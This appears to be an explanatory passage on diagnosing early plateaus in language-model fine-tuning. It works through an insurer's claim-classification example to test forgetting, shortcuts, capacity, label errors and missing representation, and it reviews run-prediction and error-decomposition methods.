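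A poor learning rate can also distort the later tests by making a useful remedy look ineffective and harmful. In experiments on Korean text, Han and colleagues reduced forgetting by raising a constant in the Adam optimiser. At low learning rates, this halved forgetting in a model with 410 million parameters and changed how much Korean it learned by at most 1%. At the high rate of 0.001, the same change prevented less than 9% of the forgetting and reduced the learning of Korean by 49%.

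The insurer tries four learning rates with three seeds each, and the best average is 78.4%. With 2,000 test claims, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so this is no improvement. Every answer is a valid yes or no, held-out loss is flat too, and the model gets 99% of its training claims right. These results rule out failed optimisation and make a lack of storage very unlikely.

The next test is to compare the base and fine-tuned models' answers to each test item. Some answers will change through guessing. For a test with k options, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* estimates the share of items lost this way as

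chance losses = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after training. If both are 70% on a four-option test, the formula gives 3%. That is too low if the model guesses on the same hard items each time. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the other 40% also scores 70%, but guessing would cost it 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the items. Testing the base model twice, with the options in a different order, would give a more direct estimate.

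Forgetting can explain an early plateau only if it hurts performance on the target task. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task and also tested how well it followed general instructions. Its instruction-following score was 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. The extra epochs did not reliably change the quality of its customer-support answers, so forgetting was not what limited the target score.

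The insurer finds that, after fine-tuning, the model newly gets 420 claims right and 260 wrong. By the formula's estimate, guessing explains 132 of the losses, and it could explain more, so the count alone is not convincing evidence of forgetting. The insurer tests the suspected ability separately with 500 questions that ask only whether one date falls between two others, in the same yes-or-no format. The base model gets 94% right and the fine-tuned model 76%. The target task needs this ability, so forgetting remains a possible cause.

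If the model had lost almost no items and still compared dates well, forgetting would have been an unlikely cause. A low count of lost items is weaker evidence when the base model scores near zero, because fine-tuning may still damage an ability the model needs to learn the task.

### Counterexamples and the amount of data

In the insurer's archive, most covered claims include an engineer's report and most rejected ones do not. A rule that predicts coverage only from whether a report is included is right for 80% of the claims. The insurer splits the test set into claims this rule gets right and claims it gets wrong.

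| Test claims | Number | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right | 1,600 | 70% | 90% | 70 | 390 |
| Rule is wrong | 400 | 70% | 30% | 190 | 30 |

Accuracy on the counterexamples is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model is relying on the report. Equal accuracy in the two groups would have ruled out this shortcut, but not untested ones.

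The shortcut alone is a poor explanation for the plateau. A cue that is right 80% of the time leaves 64% of the original push towards the core feature, by the formula in the section on shortcuts. The model should eventually have learned to use the dates, unless something made that unusually hard. The 190 lost counterexamples don't show whether the shortcut was to blame, because the model could have got them wrong by following the report, misreading the dates or both.

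The next experiment varies the amount of data. More examples usually mean more updates, a problem that *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) acknowledges in its experiments on fine-tuning models to write code. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed by training for more epochs on fewer examples. Three runs are enough to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates. The insurer's scores are below.

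| Examples | Epochs | Updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3 | 750 | 77.6% |
| 2,500 | 6 | 1,500 | 77.8% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 78.0% |

The first two runs differ only in the number of updates, and the last two only in how many different examples the model saw. Neither change clearly improved the model. If the last run had been clearly better, that would have meant the model had not reached a ceiling, and more claims from the archive might have been enough. When the insurer later tests balanced data, it should replace claims rather than add them, to keep the dataset the same size.

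### Capacity, labels and representation

A fair test of capacity requires retuning the learning rate at every rank, because the best rate can change greatly with rank. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), which used the Adam optimiser and a constant adapter multiplier for this comparison, the best rate on a mathematics dataset fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. That is a factor of 14, close to the factor of 16 predicted by the square-root rule from Chen and colleagues. The search went no higher than 0.001, so the best rate for the lowest ranks may have been higher. The best rate also depends on the type of adapter. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, it differed tenfold between two LoRA methods.

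How well a model fits its training examples helps show what limits it. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), which gave each image model its own best learning rate, most models fitted all their training examples, but a rank-1 adapter on DeiT-Small fitted only 77%, suggesting that its rank limited it. Another network, Swin-Tiny, fitted 72% at rank 1, 79% at rank 384 and 90% with full fine-tuning. Since even full fine-tuning fell short, something besides rank must have limited training there. The paper also warns that scores look too good when the same seeds are used to choose the learning rate and to report the result, so the final comparison needs new seeds.

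The insurer's scores are 77.7% at rank 4, 78.2% at rank 16, 78.1% at rank 64 and 78.5% with full fine-tuning. Training more parameters doesn't clearly raise the score, and the model already fits its training data nearly perfectly, which together rule out a lack of storage capacity as the cause.

To estimate the label ceiling, three experienced claims handlers relabel 300 randomly chosen test claims, using only the information given to the model. They agree on an answer for every claim and find that 12 of the recorded labels are wrong. A perfect model would therefore score about 96% against the recorded labels, with a 95% interval of roughly 93% to 98%, so label errors can't be the main reason for a plateau at 78%. An estimate near 80% would have been a good reason to stop training and fix the test set.

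The last test supplies the information that the model's representation may lack. Yang and Park did this with their map of cities, using shuffled coordinates as a control. In both the training and test data, the insurer adds a line to each claim stating whether the damage happened during the policy period. The score rises from 78% to 86%, but it stays at 78% when the insurer shuffles these lines among the claims, so the correct information must have produced the gain.

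If the correct line had made no difference, a missing date comparison would have been an unlikely cause. The line helped, but that doesn't show that pretraining left the model unable to compare dates, because the base model could already do so. The line also makes the dates as easy to use as the engineer's report, so it could overcome a damaged ability, a shortcut or both.

### When neither fix works alone

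The insurer now has evidence of both forgetting and a shortcut. It tries replay, then a balanced mix of claims, then both together, with the same number of updates on claims in every run.

| | Original mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 78% | 79% |
| Replay | 79% | 88% |

Each fix alone gains one point, but together they gain ten, eight more than the sum of their separate gains. The standard error of that eight-point difference is about 1.7 points if the errors in the four scores are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who tested only one fix at a time might dismiss both causes.

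Each fix alone seemed to fail because the overall score barely moved, but other measurements show that it removed the problem it targeted. With replay alone, the model gets 93% of the separate date questions right, but it still follows the engineer's report and scores only 33% on the counterexamples. With balanced data alone, it stops relying on the report and scores 70% on the counterexamples, but it still compares dates badly and scores only 81% on the other claims, down from 90%.

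*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses the same principle to find out why AI agents fail at long security tasks. Its main measure is whether an intervention gets the agent past the suspected obstacle, and success on the whole task is secondary. It also compares each helpful message with a placebo, a message of the same form without useful content, because any interruption might change what the agent does.

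Fine-tuning experiments can use similar controls. A control for balanced data would replace it with the same number of ordinary claims. Replay needs at least two controls, one with extra training steps on the claims and one with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters.

Marek and colleagues report a case where capacity and forgetting seem to interact. They pretrained small language models mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A six-million-parameter model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The same kind of model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot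 a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models had not reached the target after 100 epochs, so preventing forgetting caused them to plateau on Spanish.

They conclude that the heavily trained models had too little spare capacity. Larger models pretrained to the same loss forgot less, which supports this conclusion. But Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining also makes models more sensitive to changes in their parameters, which could produce part of the same pattern. Measuring stored bits before and after fine-tuning would test capacity more directly.

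Interactions also make it impossible to assign each part of a network a fixed share of the damage, because a block's apparent effect depends on the state of the other blocks. In their shortcut experiments, Tsoy and Konstantinov took a DeiT-Ti network trained on skewed data and replaced one of its six blocks at a time with a block trained on clean data, while the rest adapted to it. Summed over the six blocks, these replacements removed 151% of the damage. When they instead put one skewed block into an otherwise clean network, the damage summed to only 3%.

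### Why a fix is weak evidence of a cause

Replay can help even when forgetting did not cause the plateau, because it also acts as regularisation. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang found that the benefit of replay stayed about the same when they quadrupled the size of their models, so replay was probably not making up for the limited size of the smallest model.

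A fix can fail because it was poorly implemented, even if the approach was right. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers replayed text from another model's training set. Ordinary training on this text made the model forget more than it did without replay. Using the same text only to penalise changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated the forgetting. The researchers suspect that the first method forced the model to learn a new kind of text instead of keeping what it knew.

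Switching to a larger model changes more than capacity. The larger model may have been trained on different data or for longer, and Yang and Park's models varied widely even when only the random seed differed. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), including a specialised subject in pretraining improved later performance on that subject at every level of replay. Two base models can therefore differ in ways that replay during fine-tuning can't make up for. Comparing ranks within one model is a cleaner test of storage, although it reveals little about representation.

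One cause can also produce another. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, training on data with a shortcut made networks lose or stop using core features. If balanced data prevents the plateau in such a case, the shortcut started the problem, but the lost features may have kept the score low. Adding balanced data only after the plateau may then fail because the model has already lost those features, so restarting from the base model with balanced data is the better test.

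The two-by-two experiment gives stronger evidence than a single fix, but it still can't show how much of the gain came from each fix. If the insurer adds replay first, replay seems to add one point and balanced data nine, but if it adds balanced data first, balanced data seems to add one point and replay nine. Both descriptions fit the same four runs. The experiment also doesn't explain the gap between 88% and the estimated ceiling of 96%, which might come from a second shortcut, an imperfect representation or too few examples of rare kinds of damage.

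### Predicting a failed run from its first 100 steps

The full set of tests takes dozens of training runs, so an early warning that needs little compute would be useful. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score of a fine-tuning run from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how well a language model predicts the text. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run and include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how far the parameters move. The predictions come from a set of decision trees trained on the measurements and final scores of finished runs.

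The study used more than 1,300 LoRA runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored on MMLU, and kept 370 for testing. Predictions that combined the dataset measurements with the trial run had a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of them were within three points. The error was 3.50 points with the dataset measurements alone and 3.38 with the trial run alone, so each added information the other lacked. Extending the trial run from 100 to 200 steps made almost no difference.

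This is accurate enough for screening. In the main analysis, a run counted as a success if it scored above 55%. Training only the runs predicted to succeed would have cut computation by 58% and kept 94.5% of the successes. But the method needs new training data for each base model. With a few hundred runs each, the errors were 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B.

Luo and colleagues explain predictions with SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the measurements. Each measurement's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the measurements could be added. Applied to the insurer's four scores, the same rule would give replay and balanced data five points each. This splits the gain fairly but doesn't show that neither fix does much alone.

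SHAP also explains the predictor, not the training run. Suppose the datasets with many duplicates also have many wrong labels. The predictor could learn to predict low scores from the duplicates, and SHAP would attribute the low scores to them. Removing the duplicates would then do little good, because the wrong labels would remain.

Luo and colleagues tested one diagnosis. Their method predicted a score of 21.2% for one run, against a baseline (the average predicted score) of 45%. Using SHAP, they traced the low prediction to unstable loss, a poor score for "flatness" (how little the loss changes when the parameters do), many near-duplicates and many unusual examples. They lowered the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00001, changed two optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers from the data. The score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%.

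The method found a run worth repairing, but this test doesn't show which repair worked. Either the lower learning rate or the cleaner data might have produced the whole gain. A two-by-two experiment with the old and new training settings and the old and new data would have separated the two groups of changes. Luo and colleagues also describe the most important measurement inconsistently. They define "loss stability" as the variance of the loss, so a high value should mean an unstable run, but here they treat a low value as the sign of instability.

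MMLU questions have four options, so 20.2% is worse than guessing. The model may often have failed to give a valid answer, a cause that the diagnosis leaves out. Only 2.9% of the held-out runs scored above 70%, whereas Joshi and colleagues measured about 72% on general knowledge for Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning. The prompts and versions of the model may differ, but most of the runs probably made the model worse at MMLU. The predictor may therefore mainly measure how much a run will damage the model. None of its 24 measurements tests for counterexamples, lost answers or a label ceiling, so it can't separate forgetting from a change in answer format or from a shortcut.

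*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) divides the uncertainty about a run's final score into a part that a longer trial run can remove and an "intrinsic limit" that it can't. This limit measures how unpredictable the score remains, which is different from the Bayes error. If every run on a task ended at exactly 60%, the limit would be zero, whether wrong labels, a shortcut or forgetting kept the score there.

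### Dividing the error into terms

Another approach is to divide the error mathematically instead of testing fixes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, do this for classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of items that such a classifier answers. If a model is right on 80% of all items, an ideal confidence score would let it answer those 80% and decline the rest, so it would make no mistakes at 80% coverage. The gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. Their bound has five terms:

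gap ≤ Bayes error + approximation error + ranking error + statistical error + other errors

The ranking error comes from being confident about the wrong items, and the statistical error comes from testing on a limited number of items. The last term covers incomplete optimisation and differences between training and test data. The other two terms resemble those in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition, where the terms add up exactly to the error. Here the terms together only set an upper limit on the gap, so they are not shares of it. For example, the gap is always zero when a classifier answers everything, even if the Bayes error is 10%.

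The approximation term also needs a correction. The printed formula compares how often the model is right with the probability of class 1, but it should compare it with how often the best possible classifier is right. Suppose every item has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, and the model always answers 1. At 40% coverage the gap is 60 points, but the printed terms for Bayes, approximation and ranking error add up to only 40. With the intended comparison, the approximation term is 20 points and the bound holds.

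Rabanser and Papernot found in experiments that the gap grew with noisier labels, weaker models and larger differences between training and test data, which supports the general idea. But they note that the terms can interact, which makes "unique attribution challenging". For example, a stronger model often reduces both the approximation and ranking errors.

The terms also don't correspond to the causes of an early plateau. A shortcut would mostly fall under "other errors", because it does harm when the test data differ from the training data. Forgetting has no term of its own and could increase the approximation error, the ranking error or both. In the insurer's case, a large approximation error would be consistent with the model's damaged ability to compare dates, but it would not show that the base model could compare them before fine-tuning.
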